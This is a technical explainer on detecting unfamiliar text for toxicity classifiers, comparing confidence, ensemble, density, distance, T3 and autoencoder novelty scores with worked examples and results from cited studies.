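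To use the energy score, a developer therefore has to train the classifier with two outputs from the start. Someone who gets only a toxicity score from another company's service can't recover the information the energy score needs.

### High confidence on unfamiliar text

A classifier can be most confident about text that least resembles its training data, because its confidence increases with distance from the boundary that the output layer draws through the embedding space. In the two-number embeddings used earlier, "you are an idiot" was at (0.9, 0.1) and "lovely recipe, thanks" at (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the output layer computes z as five times the first number minus five times the second. The insult then has z = 4 and a toxicity score of 0.982, and the recipe comment has z = −4 and a score of 0.018. Now suppose a new comment has the embedding (3, 0.2). It is 2.1 away from the insult, much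 further than the insult is from the recipe comment, but its z is 14 and its toxicity score is above 0.999999.

Real networks are more complicated than this, but they have the same problem. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that networks built from ReLU units, a common component that makes a network piecewise linear, can be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from their training data.

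Abbas and colleagues tested softmax confidence as a novelty score, with Civil Comments as the familiar data. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, its AUROC was 0.411, which is worse than guessing. In about 59% of pairs, the classifier was more confident about the maths problem than about the news comment. A question about how many apples someone has left contains nothing abusive, so a classifier can be very sure, correctly, that it is harmless. On ToxiGen, the machine-written statements about minority groups, the AUROC was 0.658.

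Jelenić and colleagues found a similar effect when only the source of the text changed, which is called a background shift. They trained models to judge whether film reviews were positive and used Yelp reviews as the unfamiliar text. To test a semantic shift, they trained on half the topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other half as unfamiliar text. The table gives the AUROC of four confidence scores, including two that combine several predictions.

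| Shift | Model | MSP | Energy | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | RoBERTa | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| New topics | ELECTRA | 0.632 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.657 |
| New source | RoBERTa | 0.543 | 0.502 | 0.482 | 0.491 |
| New source | ELECTRA | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.413 |

None of the scores is much better than guessing on the new source, and with ELECTRA all four are worse than guessing. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that the models are more confident on Yelp reviews because these are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion. The models were also more accurate on Yelp than on the film reviews, as in Arora and colleagues' experiment. A low novelty score is therefore reasonable if the goal is to find the classifier's mistakes, but useless for detecting a new kind of text.

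### Low confidence on familiar text

A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar text. A comment such as "Well, aren't you clever" can score about 0.5 simply because readers disagree about whether it is toxic, and 1 − MSP then ranks it among the most unfamiliar texts.

When Jelenić and colleagues reduced the patent dataset to two classes, RoBERTa's AUROC with MSP rose from 0.702 to 0.897, and MSP improved in the other five runs as well. They suspect that fewer classes meant fewer ambiguous texts in the test set, so low confidence was more often a sign of unfamiliar text. Toxicity also has only two classes, but it doesn't get the same benefit because raters often disagree about which class a comment belongs in.

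### Asking several models

An ensemble can separate the two reasons for low confidence. The builder fine-tunes several copies of the classifier on the same comments, each with a different random initialization of the output layer and a different random order of training examples. The copies should give a new comment similar scores if the training comments determine what its score should be. Otherwise, each copy extrapolates differently, and the scores may spread out.

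Suppose three copies score two comments:

| Comment | Three scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.135 |

Both comments have the same mean, so p(1 − p) computed from the mean is 0.25 for each. This figure is the sum of the average p(1 − p) over the individual copies and the variance between the copies. Those two parts are 0.25 and 0 for the ambiguous comment, and 0.115 and 0.135 for the unfamiliar one. Kivlichan and colleagues use the combined figure because they want to find likely errors whatever the cause. A builder who wants to detect unfamiliar text should look at the variance separately.

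Kivlichan and colleagues train an ensemble of ten BERT models, which takes ten times the computation of a single model, both in training and in scoring each comment. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with only one trained model. This avoids the extra training, but the model still has to run many times per comment, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. Kivlichan and colleagues use ten runs per comment, and Jelenić and colleagues use 30.

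Jelenić and colleagues found only small gains from ensembles of five models on eight text datasets, with sentences from a large general collection as the unfamiliar text. The ensembles beat the MSP of a single model in 14 of 16 runs, but AUROC rose by only 0.03 on average. Jelenić and colleagues attribute the small gain to pre-training. All five copies start from the same language model and differ only in the new output layer and the randomness of fine-tuning, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Ensembles had a larger advantage in earlier studies of models trained from scratch. Distance-based scores, which need access to the training data, beat the ensembles on most of the datasets.

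### Output layers that take distance into account

Another approach is to change the output layer so that a single model becomes less confident as text gets further from its training data. Kivlichan and colleagues' benchmark includes one such model, a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) built on BERT.

1. During fine-tuning, spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between texts. Together with the shortcut connections that carry each layer's input past it, this helps to keep different texts apart, so that distances between embeddings still mean something at the last layer.
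2. An approximate Gaussian process replaces the ordinary output layer. A Gaussian process makes predictions from the similarity between a new example and the training examples. It produces a logit z and also a variance v, which is small where training comments are dense and grows with distance from them.
3. The model shrinks the logit according to the variance before applying the sigmoid. A common formula is z/√(1 + πv/8).

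If the insult at (0.9, 0.1) still has z = 4, with a variance of 0.1, its toxicity score stays at 0.98. If the strange comment at (3, 0.2) has z = 14 but a variance of 1,000, its score drops from above 0.999999 to 0.67. The builder can also use the variance v directly as a novelty score, which avoids confusing a distant comment with an ambiguous one.

SNGP needs only one pass through one model, so it takes much less compute to run than an ensemble. But the builder has to fine-tune the classifier again with the new layer, so SNGP can't be used on someone else's classifier. It also depends on the embedding, so a comment that uses "snowflake" as an insult will get a low variance if its embedding is close to those of familiar insults.

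### Training with outliers

The methods so far train the classifier only on familiar comments. A builder can also train it on examples of unfamiliar text, called outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts two standard ways to do this. Outlier exposure trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. Energy training teaches the model to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar examples, instead of targeting the probabilities.

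For energy training, the builder picks two limits, m_in for familiar examples and m_out for outliers, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

(max(0, E(x_in) − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E(x_out)))²

With m_in = −12 and m_out = −5, a familiar comment with an energy of −14 incurs no penalty. A familiar comment with an energy of −4 is 8 above its limit and incurs a penalty of 64, so training pushes its energy down. An outlier incurs no penalty at −4 and a penalty of 81 at −14. Unlike the ordinary loss, this penalty depends on the overall level of the logits, so training with it also adjusts that level.

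On the ten-class photographs, the share of unfamiliar images that Liu and colleagues' detector let through fell sharply, to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with energy training, while classification accuracy hardly changed. On a harder set with 100 classes, the detector still let through 48% with energy training. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, after the team had removed every image that also appeared in the familiar data.

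Outlier exposure trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly across the classes when text is unfamiliar. With two classes, this means a toxicity score of 0.5, which is also the right score for a comment that divides readers, so the classifier would learn to treat unfamiliar and ambiguous comments alike. Adding a third label for unfamiliar text avoids this problem.

Finding suitable outliers is also harder for comments than for photographs. A general collection of web text contains many ordinary insults. Removing exact duplicates of the training comments wouldn't remove these, and the classifier would learn to flag them as unfamiliar. If the builder uses only recipes and legal documents instead, the classifier may learn to recognise little else as unfamiliar.

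### Outliers written by a language model

Real outliers are scarce, so Abbas and colleagues train with only outliers written by a large language model. They prompt the model with a description of the text they want, then add the results to the toxic and non-toxic training comments under a third label, OOD. The probability that the classifier assigns to this label serves as the novelty score.

They report large improvements over the confidence scores across nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The share of unfamiliar texts that passed as familiar fell sharply, to zero in some cases, while accuracy on the familiar task stayed high. The test is easier than real moderation in one respect, because the training set leaves out Civil Comments examples with middling toxicity scores, where raters disagree most and a detector is most likely to confuse ambiguity with novelty.

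The obvious objection is that the outliers cover only what their writer imagined. In these experiments, the prompts name the kind of text that each test set contains, so a detector trained on artificial maths problems should recognise real ones. The results show that a language model can usefully stand in for a dataset that the builder knows about but doesn't have. They don't show that the method works for new insults, which the builder doesn't know about.

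A second difficulty is that language models wrote both the ToxiGen statements and the artificial outliers, while people wrote the familiar comments. Some of the separation could therefore come from differences between how language models and newspaper readers write. One control would be to have a language model write some ordinary reader comments, label them as familiar, and check whether the detector still works.

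Abbas and colleagues do test their detector on one kind of text that was missing from training. They trained it on outliers like those in ToxiGen and GSM8K, then tested it on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Programming exercises are about as far from news comments as maths problems are, so even a perfect result would be little evidence that the detector can flag abuse in ordinary words. A harder test would leave out one kind of abuse, such as calls to gang up on someone, from both the toxic comments and the prompts, and measure how often the detector flags it.

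Other researchers make outliers from the familiar data instead of relying on someone to imagine them. In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the familiar images closest to the boundary between classes, push their embeddings across it, and generate new images from the results. It isn't clear that this would work for toxicity. With only two classes, a toxic comment that crosses the boundary lands among the harmless ones, and a comment that stops just short of it is probably ambiguous, so neither is a new kind of comment.

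The language model that writes the outliers also has a training cutoff. It can invent words, but its training data doesn't show which words people adopt as insults after that date. To measure how much this matters, a builder can have the model write all the outliers first, then test the detector only on comments posted after the model's cutoff.

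## Novelty scores from density and distance

A builder can compare a new comment with the reference set instead of relying on the classifier's confidence. Density scores estimate how probable the comment is, given the texts in that set. Distance scores measure how far the comment's embedding is from theirs. Most of these methods need no toxicity labels and work even when the classifier is another company's service that returns only a toxicity score. They are also sensitive to features the classifier has learned to ignore, such as the subject of a comment or the site it comes from.

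### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model such as GPT-2 gives each token (a word or part of a word) in a comment a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole comment. Before scoring comments, the builder fine-tunes the model on the reference set, which makes familiar wording more probable.

Likelihood falls with every extra token, so long comments would look less familiar than short ones. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the T tokens in the comment:

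PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

Suppose the model gives the four words of "What a complete idiot" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is 5.6. If "grelbin" replaces "idiot" and has a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 56. Because perplexity averages over words, a single word has less effect in a longer comment. In a 40-word comment whose other words are about as predictable as these, the same substitution raises perplexity only from 5.6 to 7.1.

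Arora and colleagues argued in 2021 that perplexity and classifier confidence should be good at detecting different kinds of shift. Background features are independent of the label, so they cancel out of the classifier's probabilities, which leaves

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

where s stands for the semantic features. A well-calibrated sentiment classifier should therefore be about as confident on restaurant reviews as on film reviews, provided that people praise both in the same words. Perplexity depends on every word, so it should rise when the subject changes. But a change in a few semantic words can get lost among the many background ones.

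They tested this on 14 pairs of datasets, 12 with a background shift and two with a semantic shift. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, fine-tuned on the familiar dataset, and confidence (MSP) with a RoBERTa classifier of about the same size. The table gives the AUROC for five of the pairs.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
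| Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, and confidence did better on both semantic pairs. Two pairs are not much evidence that confidence is better for semantic shifts, and both involve sorting text by topic, which is quite unlike recognising a new kind of abuse. Perplexity's advantage on background shifts may also be smaller with current models. A larger version of RoBERTa closed much of the gap on one background pair, and Arora and colleagues speculate that it had learned some of the background features as well.

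Perplexity failed on some texts that people or programs had altered on purpose. Its AUROC was 0.196 on familiar sentences with "and true is true" added five times, because language models predict repetition easily. A comment that repeats one insult twenty times could therefore look more familiar than one that uses it once. Perplexity was also close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535, on film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the opinion.

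### Likelihood ratios

A comment can have high perplexity because it contains a rare surname, even if it comes from the same newspaper as the reference set. A likelihood ratio corrects for this with a second language model that represents text in general. The novelty score, which the builder can divide by T as before, is

log p_pre(x) − log p_fine(x)

where p_fine comes from the model fine-tuned on the reference set and p_pre from the same model before fine-tuning. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) explains why the pre-trained model is a sensible choice for the comparison. Random typing could in theory produce any text, but it doesn't resemble any real language, whereas a large language model approximates what people write. Anyone who has fine-tuned such a model already has both versions, so the score requires no further training.

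These invented figures are average log-probabilities per token:

| Comment | Fine-tuned | Pre-trained | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Featherstonehaugh must resign over the bypass" (news site) | −4.5 | −6.0 | −1.5 |
| "What a complete grelbin" (news site) | −4.0 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| "gg, see you all next round" (game chat) | −3.5 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Perplexity ranks the comment about the bypass as the least familiar of the three. The ratio ranks it as the most familiar, because fine-tuning made it much more probable, and ranks the game chat as the least familiar. The new insult falls in the middle because both models give "grelbin" a low probability, which almost cancels out in the ratio. This is a serious drawback if the builder wants to find new insults.

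Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *What's New in My Data?*, reversed the sign of the ratio to find texts in a fine-tuning set that were new to the pre-trained model. They mixed 100 toxic examples from ToxiGen into 100,000 texts and fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Using the ratio, they detected the toxic examples with an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR95 of 34%, compared with 0.77 and 95% using only low probability under the pre-trained model.

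The difference was larger for text in ten languages other than English, where the AUROC was 0.99 with the ratio and 0.11 without it. Many characters in those languages consist of several tokens, and given the first token, the model can predict the rest almost perfectly. But the toxicity test was easier than scoring comments, because each example was 1,024 tokens long and the fine-tuned model had already trained on the examples it scored.

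### Mahalanobis distance

The remaining methods work on embeddings. The simplest distance score is how far a comment's embedding z lies from the mean μ of the reference set, but this ignores how widely the reference texts spread in each direction. Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account by using the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together:

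D(x) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

If the dimensions are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance divides each difference from the mean by the standard deviation in that dimension before computing the distance. For example, suppose a reference set has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so the first point scores 2/2 = 1 and the second scores 2/0.5 = 4. The second point scores higher because reference texts often lie 2 away from the mean in the first dimension but almost never in the second. Some papers leave out the square root and would report 1 and 16, which doesn't change the order.

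With toxicity labels, the builder can also compute separate means for toxic and harmless comments and score a new comment by its distance to the nearer mean.

How well Mahalanobis distance works depends heavily on the data. In an illustration by Ganguly and colleagues with 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, it has an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance. On their six toxicity benchmarks, however, it reaches only 0.62 to 0.73, possibly because the benchmarks' reference set combines several sources, which a single mean and covariance matrix describe poorly.

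The choice of embedding also matters. Fine-tuning teaches a toxicity classifier to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and its embeddings may place comments from a new site among the old ones. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measured distances in a pre-trained language model without fine-tuning. For text from a different domain, FPR95 was 0% in most tests, better than with fine-tuned models. Ganguly and colleagues explain such results by saying that pre-trained models keep each domain in its own cluster, whereas fine-tuning breaks up the clusters and leaves gaps where unfamiliar text can go undetected. This is a good reason to use a general embedding model when the concern is text from a new source, but it offers little evidence about detecting a new insult on the same site.

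### Nearest neighbours and local density

The k-nearest-neighbour score, or kNN, drops the mean and looks at individual reference texts. It is the distance from the new comment to its k-th closest text in the reference set:

kNN(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

With k = 3, a comment counts as familiar only if at least three reference texts lie close to it, so one stray reference text isn't enough.

The three comments from the earlier example show why nearest-neighbour distance can work better than distance to a single mean. "You are an idiot" is at (0.9, 0.1), "what a fool you are" at (0.8, 0.2) and "lovely recipe, thanks" at (0.1, 0.9), so their mean is (0.6, 0.4). A new comment at (0.5, 0.5) is neither an insult nor about cooking, yet it is only 0.14 from the mean, closer than any of the three. Its nearest neighbour is 0.42 away, whereas the two insults are 0.14 apart, so with k = 1 it scores three times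 as high as either insult.

Local outlier factor, or LOF, also considers how tightly the neighbours are packed. In simplified form, the local density of a text is 1 divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and

LOF(x) = (average local density of x's neighbours) / (local density of x)

The full definition of LOF also sets a minimum for each distance so that near-identical texts don't distort the result. A comment that is 0.3 from all its neighbours has a kNN score of 0.3 wherever it lies. If those neighbours are 0.1 from their own neighbours, its LOF is 3. If they are also 0.3 from theirs, its LOF is 1, which is not unusual. Adjusting for local density is useful for reader comments, because thank-you messages are nearly all alike while arguments about local politics vary widely.

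### One-class SVM

A one-class support vector machine, or one-class SVM, learns a boundary around the reference set. It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. In the space that the kernel defines, training finds the plane that separates the reference texts from the origin by the widest margin. The novelty score is

ρ − Σ α_i exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²)

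Training determines the weights α_i and the offset ρ, and the builder chooses γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Most weights are usually zero, so the detector needs to store only the texts with non-zero weights, called support vectors. A comment with a score above 0 lies outside the boundary.

The builder also chooses ν, the largest share of reference texts that may fall outside the boundary. This helps when the reference set contains some abuse, because the detector doesn't have to treat every reference text as familiar. However, it leaves out the unusual texts, so a common insult would stay inside the boundary while a polite comment about an obscure hobby might fall outside it.

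### Data and computing costs

The storage and arithmetic figures below assume a reference set of 40,000 texts, embeddings of 1,024 numbers, and four bytes per number. Embedding each comment takes one extra pass through an embedding model.

| Score | Data needed | What the builder stores | Work per new comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Unlabelled texts for fine-tuning | One language model | One pass through it |
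| Likelihood ratio | The same | Two language models | One pass through each |
| Mahalanobis distance | More texts than embedding dimensions, ideally many more | A mean and a covariance matrix, about 4 MB | About 1 million multiplications |
| kNN | Examples of every familiar kind of text | All embeddings, about 164 MB | About 41 million multiplications |
| LOF | Enough texts of each kind to estimate local density | All embeddings and their local densities | About the same as kNN |
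| One-class SVM | Examples of every familiar kind of text | Support vectors, at least 2,000 of them if ν = 0.05 | At least 2 million multiplications |

Approximate search can make kNN much faster. kNN is also the easiest of these detectors to update, because the builder only has to add new embeddings or delete old ones. A one-class SVM needs retraining, which becomes slow on large reference sets.

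### Comparing detectors on the same embeddings

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2026) compared ten detectors on 12 text datasets. They embedded each dataset in 33 ways, using older models, open-weight language models and OpenAI's embedding models. They trained the detectors only on normal text, such as legitimate phone messages, then tested them on picking out abnormal text, such as spam. The table gives the average AUROC of six detectors. The first results column uses the best embedding for each detector and dataset, and the second averages over all 33.

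| Detector | Best embedding | Average over all embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| kNN (k = 3) | 0.907 | 0.777 |
| One-class SVM | 0.897 | 0.747 |
| Autoencoder | 0.895 | 0.789 |
| LOF (30 neighbours) | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| DPAD | 0.873 | 0.751 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.850 | 0.701 |

The autoencoder, DPAD and Deep SVDD are neural networks that must be trained on the embeddings before they can score text. Xiao and Fan conclude that these deep detectors have no advantage on embeddings from large language models, and that kNN does best on average. Both conclusions are based on the first column, where the choice of embedding depends on test results that a builder without labelled examples of unfamiliar text wouldn't have. In the second column, the autoencoder and LOF are slightly ahead of kNN, but the differences are small compared with the effect of the embedding. With GloVe, an embedding method from 2014 that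 gives a word the same numbers in every context, kNN averaged only 0.676.

None of the datasets is about toxicity. The closest are two collections of film reviews, because their normal (positive) and abnormal (negative) reviews share a subject and differ in attitude. Even with the best embedding, kNN had an AUROC of only 0.734 on one and 0.801 on the other, compared with 0.946 on spam messages and 0.975 or more on five tests that separate Wikipedia articles by type.

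In a smaller experiment, Xiao and Fan gave Mistral-7B, a small and now quite old open-weight model, 100 normal texts and asked it to rate how abnormal new ones were. It scored 0.731 and 0.821 on the film reviews, while kNN on embeddings from a related model scored 0.547 and 0.537. Over all 12 datasets, however, kNN averaged 0.792 and the prompted model only 0.559. Embedding distances detected changes of subject well, but the language model was better at recognising changes of attitude. Toxicity is often a matter of attitude, so on this evidence a distance score is likely to miss a rude comment about a familiar subject.

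### How Trust The Typical works

*Trust The Typical* (T3) combines several neighbourhood measures and reports much better results than plain kNN. Ganguly and colleagues adapted it from Forte, a method for images. T3's reference set contains only acceptable text, so it treats unfamiliar text as harmful.

1. The team collects about 40,000 safe instructions and conversations with chatbots from public datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.
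2. Three embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each convert every text to an embedding, which is then scaled to length 1.
3. Each reference text gets a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Two measures compare a new text with these balls. Precision is 1 if the text falls inside at least one ball and 0 if it falls inside none. Density is the number of balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference texts.
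4. Each new text also gets a ball, which reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts in the batch. Recall is the share of reference texts inside this ball, and coverage is 1 if there is at least one.
5. Four measures in three embedding spaces give 12 numbers per text. The team fits either a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class SVM to the 12 numbers for safe texts. The novelty score is high when a new text's numbers fit poorly.

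To avoid comparing reference texts with themselves, the team splits the reference set into halves and treats one half as the new batch.

In a small example, four reference texts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and k = 1, so each has a ball of radius 1. A batch of new texts lies at 1.4, 2.6, 6 and 6.2.

| New text | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
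| At 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At 6, if the batch lacks the text at 6.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The text at 6 is unfamiliar by all four measures as long as another new text lies close to it. Without that neighbour, its ball extends down to 2.6 and includes the reference text at 3, so the text looks more familiar by recall and coverage. A text's novelty score therefore depends partly on which other new texts are scored with it.

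That dependence accounts for much of T3's low error rate. With all four measures, FPR95 was below 2% on each of four test sets. With only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, it was between 21% and 35%. A platform where only one comment in a hundred is toxic would rarely receive many similar toxic comments together, so its FPR95 could be closer to the higher range. Comments that arrive one at a time provide no batch for the other two measures.

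The method otherwise needs little data or computing time. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with 1,000 reference texts and took about 150 milliseconds to score 64 texts on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor.

### T3's results

The table gives FPR95 for T3 with a one-class SVM, for three moderation systems, and for two plain distance scores. Davidson and OffensEval are collections of hateful and offensive tweets.

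| Method | Civil Comments | Davidson | OffensEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 17.2% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Perspective API | 14.1% | 10.7% | 51.7% |
| PolyGuard | 54.5% | 22.2% | 53.2% |
| DuoGuard | 67.4% | 61.7% | 75.2% |
| kNN | 87.9% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.7% | 97.6% | 96.5% |

Ganguly and colleagues compare T3 with "the best baseline", DuoGuard, a small open moderation model. T3's figure is 2.0% on OffensEval, against DuoGuard's 75.2%, and 3.5% on Davidson, against 61.7%. But Perspective API did better than DuoGuard on both datasets, so T3's advantage over the strongest alternative is about 26-fold on OffensEval and threefold on Davidson. Perspective API did better than T3 on Civil Comments. The familiar and harmful texts came from different datasets, which may explain part of T3's result.

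The results also depended on the embeddings. When the team repeated these tests with larger embedding models, T3's FPR95 ranged from 13% to 46% on the six toxicity benchmarks, and was about 40% on OffensEval with the one-class SVM. T3 still did far better than the plain distance scores, but a newer or larger embedding model may not preserve the 2.0%.

T3's AUROC with the one-class SVM varied little across toxic prompts in 14 languages, from 0.977 to 0.982. DuoGuard did better in five of them, including English and Chinese, but fell to 0.825 in Russian. Ganguly and colleagues describe T3 as trained only on English, but their reference set for this test was 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant, which includes many other languages. The result shows that T3 works in languages missing from its reference set only if those prompts were all in English.

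Another test measured over-refusal, where a safety system rejects harmless requests because they look dangerous. It used OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, together with toxic ones. T3 had an FPR95 of 22.2% with the mixture model and 25.2% with the one-class SVM, compared with 14.8% for a version of Llama Guard and 43.5% for DuoGuard. The reference set for this test was 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so T3 had already been fitted to similar borderline requests. The general reference set might well produce more false alarms. A platform could similarly add harmless comments that its moderators had wrongly removed to its own reference set.

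T3 failed when the familiar and harmful texts were nearly the same. Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset contains pairs of chatbot responses, one preferred by a person and one rejected. With the preferred responses as the reference set, T3 and every other method the team tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. The two responses in a pair may differ by a single word, and the preferred ones contain a lot of profanity. Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference set, since a detector can't treat profanity as unfamiliar if the set is full of it. Yet they list hh-rlhf as one of four sources of safe text in their settings for the main toxicity tests. A newspaper's accepted comments would cause a similar problem, because they share many words and arguments with those its moderators reject.

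## Novelty scores from reconstruction error

A reconstruction score measures how badly a neural network restores a comment after compressing it. The builder trains the network to compress and restore the reference texts, then scores new comments without comparing them with stored texts. Contrary to the method's assumption, a network trained only on familiar text often restores unfamiliar text just as well. In the main test on toxic comments, the method worked only when training also used labelled comments from the other class.

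### How an autoencoder scores a comment

The network is called an autoencoder. Its encoder takes a list of n numbers, x, and reduces it to a much shorter list, z, in a narrow middle layer. Its decoder expands z back into n numbers, x̂. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction error on the reference set as small as possible:

error(x) = (1/n) Σ (x_j − x̂_j)²

The same error is the novelty score for a new text. Some papers use the distance ‖x − x̂‖ instead, which ranks texts in the same order.

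The middle layer is narrow because a network with a wide enough one could learn to copy any input, and its reconstruction error would be low for all of them. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) explains this and gives the usual example of a network trained on handwritten digits failing to restore a picture of a shoe.

For text, the autoencoder's input is usually an embedding. *Semantic-Aware Advanced Persistent Threat Detection Using Autoencoders on LLM-Encoded System Logs* (2026) applies the method to computer security, training an autoencoder only on embeddings of records of normal computer activity. Most normal records then had a low reconstruction error, while records of an attack had a much higher one.

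An autoencoder for embeddings needs little compute and memory to run. One with layers of 1,024, 256, 64, 256 and 1,024 units has about 560,000 weights, which take up 2.2 MB. Scoring a comment takes about 560,000 multiplications, far fewer than a nearest-neighbour search through a large reference set.

The builder can also train the decoder to restore the comment's tokens. The error is then the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the decoder gives to the correct token. Suppose it gives the words of "What a complete idiot" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The error is 0.20. If "grelbin" replaces "idiot" and gets a probability of 0.01, the error rises to 1.26. The score is therefore sensitive to single words, which an embedding may blur. But a decoder that can also use the preceding words will predict common phrases without much help from the middle layer, and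 its error then behaves much like perplexity.

### A linear example

The simplest autoencoder is linear and has one number in its middle layer. Suppose five reference texts have the embeddings (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). They all lie on the line x₁ = x₂, so the autoencoder can restore them perfectly by keeping only their component along (1, 1). The encoder computes z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the decoder returns (z/√2, z/√2), so both output numbers are the average of x₁ and x₂.

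| New text | Restored as | Distance between the two | Distance to nearest reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (30, 30) | (30, 30) | 0 | 39.6 |

The point (30, 30) is far from every reference text but has zero reconstruction error, because the error measures only distance from the diagonal. Mahalanobis distance also measures distance along the diagonal. The reference texts have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, so (30, 30) is about 21 standard deviations from their mean.

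Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder has this weakness. A fully trained one keeps the d directions in which the reference set varies most. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the autoencoder restores x as xVVᵀ. Now take any point a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

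aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so a has an error of 0, however large the numbers in c. In the example, c is 42.4 for the point (30, 30).

Many embedding models scale every text's embedding to length 1, which rules out a point like (30, 30), but a text far from the reference texts can still have a low reconstruction error. If all the reference texts were close to (0.71, 0.71), a linear autoencoder that kept the direction (1, 1) would also perfectly reconstruct (−0.71, −0.71), the point of length 1 furthest from (0.71, 0.71).

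### Training on mild abuse and testing on threats

In *Toxicity Detection in Online Comments with Limited Data*, Lübbering, Pielka and colleagues (2021) tested autoencoders on kinds of abuse missing from the training data. They used Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, which have six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, insult, threat and identity hate. They trained the models only on harmless comments and comments whose only label was "toxic", which they considered a weak form of toxicity. They then tested the models on threats, insults and identity hate, and on more of these weakly toxic comments. Each test set combined its toxic comments with the same 10,000 harmless ones.

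The study compared four small neural networks:

- Plain network: an ordinary classifier with four hidden layers.
- MIMO: an ensemble of three classifiers inside a single network.
- One-class autoencoder: trained to restore toxic comments, with no harmless comments in training.
- Two-class autoencoder: trained to restore toxic comments well and harmless comments badly.

The main measure was AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, a researcher ranks the comments from most to least toxic by the model's score, then lowers the threshold one comment at a time and records precision and recall at each step. A common shortcut is to average the precision at each toxic comment. If two of five comments are toxic and rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the other, so AUPR is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, AUPR has no fixed value for a random ranking. That value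 is roughly the share of toxic comments in the test set, which is 6.1% for threats (654 of 10,654 comments) but 51.7% for insults, so scores on different test sets aren't directly comparable.

The table gives AUPR as a percentage. The figure before each arrow is for training on 250 toxic and 1,250 harmless comments, and the figure after it is for 5,000 toxic and 60,000 harmless ones. The one-class autoencoder used only the toxic comments.

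| Test set | Guessing | One-class autoencoder | Plain network | MIMO | Two-class autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild toxicity | 14.6 | 14.4 → 14.4 | 49.1 → 51.0 | 49.8 → 53.2 | 47.7 → 51.8 |
| Threats | 6.1 | 5.7 → 5.7 | 50.9 → 62.9 | 47.3 → 67.9 | 65.0 → 67.9 |
| Insults | 51.7 | 53.3 → 53.3 | 91.9 → 93.5 | 91.9 → 94.0 | 92.5 → 93.4 |
| Identity hate | 16.6 | 16.1 → 15.9 | 76.4 → 81.5 | 75.6 → 82.5 | 78.4 → 81.7 |

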